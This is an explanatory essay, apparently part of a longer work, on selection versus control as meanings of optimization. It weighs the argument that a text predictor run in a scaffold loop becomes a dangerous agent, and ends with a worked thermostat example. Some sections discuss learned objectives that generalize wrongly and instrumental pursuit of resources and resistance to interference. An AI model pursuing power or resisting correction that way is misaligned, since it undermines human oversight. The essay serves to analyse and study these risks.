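# Selection and control: two meanings of optimization, and which of them the argument about predictors in loops needs

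## Two meanings of optimization, and the argument that a predictor in a loop becomes an agent

In AI research, an optimizer is a system that reaches outcomes that rank high by some standard and would rarely happen by chance. The word covers two rather different activities, selection and control. Selection means comparing several candidates and keeping the best, as when an engineer tests a hundred wing shapes on a computer and builds one of them. Control means steering a single course of events by responding to feedback, as when a pilot lands a plane in gusty weather.

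A language model predicts text, and something that only predicts seems to have no aims of its own. But programmers now routinely put these models in programs that call them repeatedly, carry out the actions their output describes, and return the results. Some researchers argue that this loop turns a predictor into an agent with goals, and that a capable enough agent of this kind would be dangerous. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on whether the loop selects, controls, or does both.

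### Predictors, scaffolds and loops

A predictor is a model trained to output what comes next. A language model predicts text, which is split into short pieces called tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A program draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building AI that people can correct and switch off, uses "predictor" only for models trained purely for predictive accuracy, with no later adjustment that makes their probabilities match real frequencies less closely.

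Commercial models do not meet that standard. Developers first train them as predictors, then adjust them with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they score highly with people or on automatic tests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats this adjustment as the usual way a language model becomes goal-directed. The argument about loops does not depend on the adjustment, so a pure predictor is the simpler case to begin with.

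On its own a predictor produces text and nothing else. To make it do anything, programmers write a scaffold (many call it a harness): an ordinary program that queries the model and acts on its output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The output is either a closing message or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, appends what came back to the prompt, and queries the model again. Stripped of detail, that is five lines:

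```
text = instructions + task
repeat:
    reply = predictor(text)
    if reply requests no action: stop
    text = text + reply + result of carrying out the action
```

A looped predictor is a predictor together with its scaffold. Between passes, only the text and the outside world change. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole history with every request, or a shorter summary when the history grows too long. The model stores nothing between calls. Any consistency of purpose over a hundred steps must therefore come from the recorded text and the model's fixed tendencies in continuing it.

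The five lines also don't compare possible actions. Each pass produces one reply, and the scaffold executes it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to robots and, as a principle, limits each turn to one tool call, followed by a new observation before the next, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to foresee. Many engineers would call the result an agent. At a developer workshop, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

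### Optimization power

If the question is whether such a loop optimizes, it helps to have a measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that later writers on the subject still start from. It requires a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worse to better. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

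optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a school could arrange its timetable in 4,096 ways and adopts the fourth best. Four of the 4,096 timetables are at least that good, which is one in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, so the school's planning shows 10 bits of optimization power. Choosing the best timetable would have shown 12. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40. The measure uses a logarithm because interesting cases are far rarer than that. Randomly shuffling letters, for example, would take vastly more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

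The formula depends on a ranking and a baseline, both of which somebody has to supply. If the ranking can be chosen after the fact, a coin flipped thirty times scores 30 bits, because someone can declare that the exact sequence it produced was the aim. Yudkowsky guards against this by crediting a system with preferences only if doing so shortens the description of what it does. A coin that always lands heads isn't credited with a desire for heads, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as the description can get. The baseline is the set of probabilities that would have held had nothing been optimizing. It seems natural to count all arrangements of the timetable equally, but for most events in the world there is no list of arrangements to count.

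Readers of the post objected that the number doesn't account for effort. A process that climbs the only hill in a landscape gets the same score as one that finds the highest peak among thousands, provided the same fraction of each landscape is at least as high as the point reached. The reply in the comments was that effort is a separate quantity. That is fair, but it means the number measures only how small a target the process hit, not how the process hit it.

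### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, starts from that omission and asks what the "space of possibilities" is. In some cases all the possibilities are available to be tried, while in others only one of them ever happens.

Simulated annealing is the standard example of selection. The algorithm builds a candidate, such as a setting of a neural network's weights, gets a score for it, then alters it and scores the new version. It usually keeps improvements, and early on it also accepts some worse versions to avoid getting stuck. After many rounds it outputs a single answer. The algorithm can construct any candidate in the space, a candidate's score does not depend on the candidates tried before it, and bad candidates do no harm beyond using computing time. The simplest selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects the rest in a single round.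 Selection can achieve much more over many rounds, as natural selection does.

A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. Its sensor readings determine how its fins move, and that movement changes the next readings. This loop continues until the missile hits or misses. The missile flies only one path, with no trial flights first, and a wrong turn early on limits where it can go later. We can fully judge the flight only once it is over.

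Yudkowsky's formula is easier to apply to annealing than to the missile. With annealing, the candidates and the scoring rule are written down, so anyone can compare the final answer with a randomly drawn one. The missile's alternatives are flights that never took place. Suppose that one flight in a thousand would hit if the fins moved at random, and one in twenty if they stayed locked straight ahead. A hit counts as about 10 bits of optimization measured against the random fins and a little over 4 against the locked fins, and neither baseline is the correct one. Demski calls the measurement of a controller "very subjective" for this reason, and adds that even the goal may have to be inferred, since a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

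The examples are clear, but the general difference between selection and control is harder to define. Demski considers several possible criteria and finds problems with each.

Selection can't be cleanly separated from control by whether a process has explicit candidates, though that is the most obvious mark of selection. A clever search has to choose which candidate to test next, each test takes time that can't be recovered, and the search makes this series of choices only once, so a small controller steers it. Some algorithms even build a model of which regions look promising. One can also optimize without any candidates. For example, setting the derivative of (x − 3)² to zero and solving gives the minimum, x = 3, without considering any other value.

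Quality of feedback is a more promising way to distinguish selection from control, but it doesn't separate them cleanly. Annealing gets a full evaluation of each candidate, whereas the missile gets only partial information. In the limit where evaluating a candidate becomes infinitely difficult, a search does turn into control, because it can only produce one answer without testing it. Yet stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, uses noisy estimates from small samples of data, and game programs that look ahead through possible moves cannot compute a move's true value. Demski still places both firmly with selection. Similarly, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

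For Demski, control doesn't require earlier choices to change the options available later. He counts the multi-armed bandit as control, a standard problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, even though pulling a lever doesn't change the odds on any machine. His reason is that the player actually wins or loses money on each pull and has to trade off learning about the machines against profiting from the best one found so far.

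Demski's preferred way to distinguish selection from control is by whether an algorithm runs offline or online. In an offline algorithm only the final result matters, so poor attempts along the way do no harm, while in an online algorithm every step matters as it happens. This distinction explains some confusion in machine learning, where researchers conceived reinforcement learning as a way for a system to learn while acting but mostly use it to produce a finished system. But evolution by natural selection is surely a selection process, and it runs online, because its failed candidates live and die in the same world as the successful ones.

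The last proposal distinguishes selection from control by point of view. Calling something selection is a claim that it contains options and evaluates them, while calling it control is a claim about its effects, whatever happens inside. But we can take either view of either kind of system. Engineers look at a training algorithm from outside when they ask how well the one model it produces will do on new data. Decision theorists look at a controller from inside when they assign it beliefs and preferences. On this reading, selection and control would be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Demski says at the outset that he has no precise formal statement to offer, and ends the essay "still somewhat confused" about the matter.

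The distinction between selection and control can be useful even without a definition, because annealing and the missile clearly differ. For predictors in loops, it means that a system that is an "optimizer" in one sense is not automatically one in the other, and conclusions that rest on the label don't automatically carry over either.

### A narrower definition: search on the inside

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which settled the question by stipulating a definition. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. What the system achieves in the world is irrelevant to the definition. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in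 very reliably, but the optimizing was done by the person who looked through possible designs for the cap. Similarly, the procedure that trains an image classifier is an optimizer, but the classifier it produces generally is not.

They drew the line there because they were worried that a trained network might contain a search of its own, aimed at something that merely coincided with the training goal. They imagine a system that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors, or to seek red things. If it learned to seek red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture it will competently make its way to the furniture. An objective stored inside the system and pursued by search would explain why it remains competent in the new maze but doesn't do what was intended.

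The definition excludes systems that pursue a target without searching. A guided missile might use a simple world model to track where its target is heading and a formula to calculate its turns. It would not count as an optimizer, because it doesn't search. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like at some point short of explicit search. He thinks a system that never searches could still push hard in a harmful direction, though it would be less likely to do so by planning a deception in advance. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they are worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume search is enough to produce one, but say it remains unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

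Another option is to drop the word "control" and ask separately whether a system searches internally and whether, seen from outside, it pushes the world towards a narrow set of results. A system can do the first without the second. A route planner with a badly wrong map can search through many routes and still choose one that doesn't reach the destination, because it evaluates routes on the map rather than on the actual roads. This division is tidier than Demski's, but it leaves out the role of feedback in getting from internal search to results in the world, which matters for looped predictors.

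### The argument

A model that only predicts text can end up producing goal-directed behaviour by at least five routes:

1. It imitates an agent. People who want things wrote much of its training text, and a plausible continuation of such text wants things too.
2. A user conditions it on success. The prompt records a desired result and leaves blank the step that led to it, and the model fills in an action that would probably have come before such a result.
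3. Goal-directed reasoning arises inside it as an aid to prediction. A predictor has limited computation to spend, and one that weighs the consequences of spending it here or there might predict better.
4. Developers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to accomplish some goal.
5. An outer program uses it to forecast the results of many different actions, and selects an action on the strength of the forecasts.

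Imitation is probably the most common of these in practice, and reasoning that arises unbidden inside the network is the most speculative. The outer program is different from all the rest because the goal sits in plain view, in a line of code that ranks forecasts. The model can be as innocent as one likes. The argument about looped predictors leans chiefly on this route, and runs as follows:

1. A good predictor can give the likely result of each available action.
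2. A simple loop can pick the action with the best predicted result, carry it out, and feed back what happened.
3. The whole then steers the world towards an outcome.
4. Capable steering brings with it the pursuit of resources and resistance to interference.

If all four premises hold, a harmless predictor is a few lines of code away from a dangerous agent.

People who want predictors to be safe accept much of this argument. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates the probability of statements about the world and has no goals. They warn that a user could turn it into an agent, even by accident, just by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, executing the answers through a scaffold, and adding the new observations to the next question. They recommend a guardrail, a second copy of the system that blocks outputs likely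 to cause harm.

In a later, more mathematical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a predictor can forecast what agents do, and what its own answers will cause, without choosing those answers for their effects. The main condition is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Any agency the system needs then goes into the scaffold, where auditors can read it. But their safety result covers only the predictor. They leave the safety of agents built on top of it, which is the subject of the argument about loops, outside the paper's scope.

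### What "put it in a loop" can mean

The two versions of the argument describe different loops. In the outer-program route, the scaffold collects forecasts for many actions and keeps the best, but as described it doesn't need to observe what happens next. In the warning about Scientist AI, the scaffold requests an action, performs it and reports back, without ranking any options. Premise 2 joins the two with an "and", and much of the argument's force comes from combining them.

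A loop that only picks might call the predictor twenty times about the same decision, once for each option, compare the twenty forecasts and stop. That is selection. The world stands still while it runs. A loop that only feeds back is the five-line program above, which is control: one action, one result, next action. A loop that does both needs no more lines than the other:

```
text = goal + what has happened so far
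repeat:
    options = actions the predictor lists, given text
    choice = the option with the best predicted result
    text = text + choice + what happened when it was carried out
```

This last program is a controller with a selection process inside, which is the standard way to build a powerful controller, and it is the only one of the three that satisfies premise 2 as written. The coding agent that Bolin describes runs on the other program. If that agent weighs alternatives, it does so within the model's computation or in the text the model generates before choosing a tool call, not in the scaffold's code.

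Something few people would call an agent can also score options by their predicted consequences. The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design compares the predicted harm of releasing an answer with the predicted harm of withholding it, and withholds the answer if the difference passes a threshold. This makes it a filter, the weakest kind of selection in Demski's scheme, and it has limited influence on outcomes because it can only veto answers.

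### Where the premises are open to dispute

Premise 1 requires more than fluency, because a model of text predicts what people would write about the result of an action, which may differ from the result. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that adding "only make true statements" to a prompt does not solve this, because people given that instruction still make mistakes and lie, and a good model of text reflects that. Records also show what followed when people took an action for their own reasons, whereas a scaffold needs a prediction of what would follow if it took the action now. Someone who learned from records alone might conclude that carrying umbrellas brings rain. The 2026 design tries to address both problems by separating "someone wrote that X" from "X is true" and by treating each released prediction as an intervention from outside. An ordinary language model has neither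 feature built in. It may still do well enough on familiar tasks, which people have written about extensively, so these problems seem to limit where the premise applies rather than refute it.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* objects to premise 2 because the outer program doesn't have to include argmax, the operation that returns whichever option scores highest. A conventional program can call the predictor for narrow jobs, check the results, and keep the overall plan in code that people wrote. This is true, and it would be a sensible way to build things. But premise 2 is only the claim that somebody *could* add argmax, so the objection doesn't refute it. The objection does show that a system with a loop doesn't necessarily pick the best predicted outcome.

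Premise 3 assumes that choosing well among forecasts amounts to acting well in the world. Bengio and colleagues describe how this goes wrong. Where a learned model is overconfident, a search for the best option turns up "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Searching harder makes this worse, since more options mean more chances to hit an error that looks attractive. Feedback is the natural remedy because it lets the system notice that the option it picked did not turn out as forecast. Picking among forecasts and feeding back results therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, so the combined loop deserves to be taken more seriously than either half.

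The same premise rightly concerns "the whole". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the practice of drawing conclusions about agents from questions put to the bare model. A model inside a scaffold differs from the bare one in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and good behaviour would have to persist despite all of those differences. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary, but the logic is sound. Reassuring answers do not show that the looped predictor is safe, nor do alarming ones show that it will act on what it wrote.

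Premise 4 draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a competent system reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and gain control of its surroundings, because these help it achieve the goal. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe such subgoals as near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) analyzes the idea using decision theory and is more cautious. It argues that the claim has at least some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals.

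Premise 4 does not depend on the predictor having goals of its own to protect. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* distinguishes goal-seeking that appears in the sequence of outputs from goal-seeking that belongs to the model. A perfect predictor could write out every step of a ruthless plan with no stake in its success, as a novelist can. The essay acknowledges that such instructions are equally dangerous whichever system wrote them. It favours predictors because they are harder to push into writing such plans by accident, and easier to inspect because they have no reason to hide anything. These advantages make trouble less likely, but they don't affect premise 4's claim about how the loop behaves once somebody has built it and given it a goal.

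The argument's weak point is the word "steering", which can mean what the missile does in premise 3 but has to mean more than that in premise 4. Premise 4 needs a system that would discover that resources and self-protection are useful means, which a missile will never do, however accurate it gets.

### Consequentialist agency, and four questions

The missing ingredient is consequentialist agency, which means choosing actions because of their predicted effects on the world, across many kinds of situation. A chess program chooses moves for their predicted effects but doesn't qualify, because it can consider only legal moves and so will never try to win by distracting its opponent. Premise 4 requires a system that can use almost anything as a means.

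Other writers use "agent" more loosely, and some of the disagreement about looped predictors is about what the word means. Bengio and colleagues in 2025 define agency by three properties that come in degrees: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They hold that loss of control becomes a danger only when all three are present. They also note that even a model with no fine-tuning can serve goal-directed ends if the scaffold writes a goal into each prompt. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a much less demanding definition, under which a question-answering system is agentic if it directs its own work towards a goal, has access to an environment, or both. Whether the original five-line loop counts as an agent depends on which definition is used.

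| Definition | What it requires | Does the five-line loop qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, in Moran's words as Willison recorded them | A model, tools and a loop | Yes |
| Agentic oracle, in *Computing with Agentic Oracles* | Goal-directed control, access to an environment, or both | Yes, through its tools alone |
| Agent, in Bengio and colleagues (2025) | Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence | To some degree, if the prompt states a goal |
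| Optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues | Internal search for what scores high on a represented objective | Only if the model searches internally |
| Consequentialist agent | Choice by predicted effects, across many kinds of situation | The loop leaves it open |

Arguing over the label will not settle much. It is more useful to put the same four questions to each system and see which answers change:

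1. Does it compare candidates?
2. Does it score them by their predicted effects on the world?
3. Does feedback change its next action?
4. When the usual means fails, does it find a new one?

Simulated annealing normally gets a yes only for comparing candidates. Its scores come from a formula that someone supplied, and they forecast effects on the world only if that formula simulates the world, as it might for the engineer's wing shapes. The scores guide which candidate it tries next, but it takes no action in between, and it cannot go outside the space of candidates it was given. The missile gets a yes only on the third question. It does not compare flights, and if a flare draws it off course, it has no means of recovering except its fins.

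A looped predictor is harder to grade. We can answer the third question by reading the scaffold's code, and the first and second too if the picking happens in the scaffold. If the picking happens in the model, the code gives no evidence either way on those two. The fourth question can be answered only by blocking the usual route and watching what happens.

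## A thermostat: feedback without foresight

A thermostat is about as simple as a controller can be. It measures the temperature of a room, switches a heater on if the reading is below a set value, and otherwise keeps it off. Like a scaffold that returns the results of actions to a language model, a thermostat uses feedback, but it contains no predictor. It therefore shows what feedback can do by itself, and people have disagreed for eighty years about whether that includes having a purpose.

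### A room in numbers

Suppose that at every step a room loses a tenth of the gap between its own temperature and the temperature outside. The heater adds 2.5 °C in any step that starts with the room below 20 °C. If T is the room's temperature, then

new T = T − 0.1 × (T − outside temperature) + 2.5 if T is below 20

The table follows a room that starts at exactly 20 °C under three sets of conditions.

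| Step | Heater, 5 °C outside | Heater, −10 °C outside | Cooler, 5 °C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 15.8 | −5.1 |
| 20 | 20.4 | 15.3 | −14.8 |
| Long run | between 18.5 and 21 | 15 | −20 |

When it is 5 °C outside, the thermostat keeps the room between 18.5 and 21 °C once it is in that range. The room falls to its lowest point, 18.5, when a step starts at 20 with the heater off, and rises to almost 21 when a step starts just below 20 with the heater on. If someone opens the windows until the room is as cold as the street, it returns to the range eight steps after they close them.

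When it is −10 °C outside, the heater runs all the time and the room settles at 15 °C, where it loses the same 2.5 degrees per step that the heater adds. The thermostat cannot correct this, because a reading of 15 produces the same action as a reading of 19.9. The heater can keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the thermostat works only while the outside temperature is above −5 °C (and below 20 °C, since it cannot cool the room).

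The cooler comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which considers what a thermostat would do if the heater it controls began to cool the room instead. Here the cooler removes 2.5 °C per step. When the room drops below 20 °C, the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room gets colder, which keeps the cooler running. The temperature falls toward −20 °C, whereas without a thermostat it would have settled at 5 °C.

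The thermostat is the same in all three columns. It has a rule that links a temperature reading to a switch position, but nothing in it represents what the switch does to the room. Only the person who installed it knew that turning the switch on would warm the room. The answer is yes to only one of the four questions, whether feedback changes the next action.

### Optimizing systems

On one well-known definition, which Kenton and colleagues take from a 2020 essay by Flint, this is already optimization. A system optimizes if it reliably reaches a small set of states, the target set, from any state in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps heading there when something disturbs it along the way. The definition doesn't require search or a stored goal. It depends on whether the system recovers, whereas optimization power depends on how unlikely the result was.

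The heated room passes easily. Its target set is the band from 18.5 to 21, and its basin includes every room temperature, as long as the power stays on and the weather is neither too cold nor too hot. It is robust to an open window, though not to someone replacing the heater with a cooler. It is also retargetable, meaning that a very small change, such as turning the dial to 18, gives it a different target.

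A ball in a valley also qualifies. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if pushed aside. It isn't retargetable, since no tiny change to the ball or the valley will make it settle halfway up. Adding a robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom would make the system more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over a fence that would have stopped it. On this view, then, optimization comes in degrees. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify either, because although the water stays in, a drop that gets out has no tendency to return.

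But these verdicts depend on how we describe the states. A satellite fails if the target is its present orbit, because a push puts it in a different orbit, but it passes if the target is "wreckage on the ground", because drag will bring it down from almost any low orbit. We can also enlarge the basin artificially. If we add a thousand idle variables to a program and have it reset them all to zero at every step, the program converges from an enormous set of states to a tiny one, although it does nothing more useful than before.

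The definition is also broad. A metal bar that is hot at one end meets it, because the bar's temperature evens out and does so again after any disturbance. The room meets it even without the thermostat, because it drifts to 5 °C from any starting temperature. The thermostat only changed the temperature at which the room settles. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. That may be right for a tree, since no part of a tree does the growing on behalf of the rest, but it is a gap for a looped predictor, because people want to know whether the danger is in the model, the scaffold or the combination.

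Demski's ranking in *Selection vs Control* makes finer distinctions at this end of the scale. Bottle caps are at the bottom because they have essentially no sensors or actuators, though they do their job well. Thermostats come next because they sense an error and act to correct it. Plants, which Demski describes as very complex thermostats, rank above them. A plant has many sensors and responses and achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no single part of it stores the target. Guided missiles and chess programs are further up. Demski suggests that someone could invent a measure of "control power" that gave bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one without requiring any search. A ball in a valley would presumably score about as low as a bottle cap.

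### What a sensor can add

A measure of something close to control power does exist. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can add to control. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. Two equally likely states give one bit and a certain state gives zero. A controller that acts without looking at the system is open-loop, and one that looks first is closed-loop. If ΔH is the amount of entropy that a controller removes, then

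ΔH (closed-loop) ≤ ΔH (best open-loop) + I(X; C)

The last term is the mutual information between the system X and the controller C, which is how many bits the controller's state provides about the system's state. As *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains, the open-loop term is the largest reduction that any fixed action achieves from any initial spread of states, so it covers more than this case.

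Suppose the room is equally likely to be at 18 °C or 20.78 °C, which is one bit of uncertainty, and it is 5 °C outside. If the heater always runs, the room ends the step at 19.2 °C or 21.7 °C. If it always stays off, the room ends at 16.7 °C or 19.2 °C. Neither fixed action removes any uncertainty, because each still leaves two equally likely temperatures. The thermostat heats the room at 18 °C but not at 20.78 °C, so the room ends at 19.2 °C in both cases and the bit of uncertainty is removed. The sensor supplied one bit, whether the room was below 20 °C, so this thermostat does as well as the bound allows.

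The bound measures how predictable the system becomes to somebody who can't see the sensor, not whether it ends up anywhere desirable. Under the heater, the room's temperature keeps moving between 18.5 and 21, while under the cooler it gets ever closer to −20. In the long run, the cooler therefore leaves less uncertainty about the temperature. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control, and say that controlling a system requires more.

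A high value doesn't show foresight either. One of their examples is a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which each new value of x is r·x·(1 − x). In the chaotic range, small differences in x grow from step to step, so uncertainty about x grows by a certain number of bits each time. To hold x near a target, a controller has to take in at least that many bits at every step. One known method waits until x comes near the target and then nudges r by a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. The sensor may have to be extremely precise, but the controller only multiplies. It doesn't have to work out what the nudges will do, because whoever chose the multiple already did.

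The inequality also covers only a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound. Adding up a day's readings therefore doesn't give a general limit on a day's control.

### The case that a thermostat has a purpose

The idea that feedback is enough for purpose goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to work out from tracking data where a plane would be when a shell arrived.

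*Behavior, purpose and teleology* studies an object only through its inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. Purpose is then a pattern in how the two are related, in which the object's distance from a goal feeds back into its behaviour and reduces that distance. A thermostat fits this description, and nobody has to look for a mind inside it. This helped people who wanted to study purpose experimentally. But the account has trouble with the cooler, because the same thermostat, following the same rule, now drives the room away from 20. Anyone who judges by inputs and outputs has to conclude that the thermostat has lost its purpose, or that its purpose is now to freeze the room, although nobody has touched it.

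Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives a similar result. As Kenton and colleagues summarize it, a system is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to optimize an objective. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and thinks it is too cold, and will correctly predict that the heater comes on. But if the heater is replaced with a cooler, the same reasoning predicts that the thermostat will leave the cooler off, and it instead turns the cooler on. One can rescue the description by adding that the thermostat wrongly believes the cooler is a heater, but "it closes the switch below 20" is then shorter and more reliable. Kenton and colleagues raise a related objection to a formal version of the stance, which counts a system as an agent if an objective helps to compress the description of its behaviour. They point out that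 the description of a device with only two possible actions is already too short to compress.

In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. If that were right, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees would have to contain a model of the room. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They replace it with a theorem that covers all good regulators but uses a weaker idea of what having a model means.

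Their version starts with a good set, the states that an observer decides to count as success. Here it could be every state with the room between 18 and 22 °C. The thermostat is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, a non-empty group of states inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. With 5 °C outside, the calculation above supplies one:

- the switch is on and the room is between 18.5 and 20, or
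- the switch is off and the room is between 20 and 21.

The observer now uses this list to assign beliefs to the thermostat. When the switch is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 18.5 and 20, and when it is off, that the room is between 20 and 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always update consistently, meaning that after each action and reading, the new belief includes every state that the old belief and the new evidence allow. The new belief may still be vaguer than the evidence justifies. In this sense every good regulator has a model of its environment.

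Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that having a model in this sense can amount to very little. Under the theorem, even a doorstop holding a door open has a model, with one belief that never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in detail with every clue. The thermostat has two beliefs, so it is much closer to the doorstop. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer decides what counts as success and which regulating set to use. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that engineers should begin by building a model.

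The cooler shows how little this kind of belief amounts to. Virgo and colleagues allow an observer to attribute a mistaken model, so the observer can still describe the thermostat as if it were in a heated room. Its switch is then permanently on, and it "believes" that the room is between 18.5 and 20 even when it is below freezing. No reading will change that belief, because "below 20" is always consistent with it. I would not call it false to say that the thermostat has a model here, but I would not expect the model to have any effect.

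### Two tests that a thermostat fails

For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions began to have different effects. In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so the mouse should go right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way more often than not, a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will go left, because that is now the likeliest way to reach the cheese. They bring in the cooler to apply the same test to the thermostat, which keeps running the cooler even though this makes a cold room colder. A rock that happens to block a pipe also wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

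Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test's result depends on whether the design process counts as part of the system. The designers would have wired the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, even though the thermostat alone isn't. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen will usually fail the test, while the training process passes it. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. This seems less damaging here than for Flint's definition, because once someone has said where the system ends, anybody can swap the heater for a cooler and see what happens.

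Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask for much more than regulation and reach a much stronger conclusion. Their agent accepts goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger. Its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that the choices of such an agent reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

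√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. If a worn switch starts the heater only some of the time, the agent can commit to pressing it n times and seeing the heater start either at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent picks "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. The value of r at which its choice changes is near the middle of the likely results, so it gives an estimate of how reliable the switch is. If the switch works half the time and the agent always does as well as possible, 51 presses guarantee an error no larger than 0.1. If the agent manages only half of the best possible success rate, the same guarantee takes 101 presses.

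Richens and colleagues also tested this method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

None of this applies to a thermostat. One can test a thermostat only by turning its dial, and its output shows only whether the reading is below the setting. For a given reading and setting, the output is the same whether the wires lead to a heater, a cooler or nothing, so it contains no information about what the switch does. The "beliefs" in the regulator theorem came from the observer, who used the room's equation to work out the regulating set. Richens and colleagues prove a related result for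 myopic agents, which pursue only goals that the next state can satisfy. Even a perfect myopic agent's behavior need not reveal anything about the probabilities in its environment.

They are equally unimpressed by the 1970 theorem, which they read as showing only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes entropy must act deterministically, a condition met even by a controller that does the same thing in every state. Their own theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. It also assumed an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, though for agents that randomize, the result requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also showed that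 competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

### Adding foresight to the same room

The disagreement becomes easier to judge if we improve the thermostat one piece at a time.

Suppose the device has the room's equation and a thermometer outside, and heats whenever it forecasts that the room would otherwise end the step below 20 °C. With 5 °C outside, the room now stays between 20 and 22.5 and never falls below the target. The improvement is modest, because the forecast falls below 20 exactly when the room is below about 21.7, so an ordinary thermostat set to 21.7 would behave identically. The forecast helps only when the weather changes, because the threshold then adjusts automatically. It doesn't help with the cooler, since the device predicts only what will happen if it does nothing, not what its own switch will do. For the cyberneticists and anyone taking the intentional stance,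 the device had a purpose before this change and still has one, while on the stricter views it still isn't an agent.

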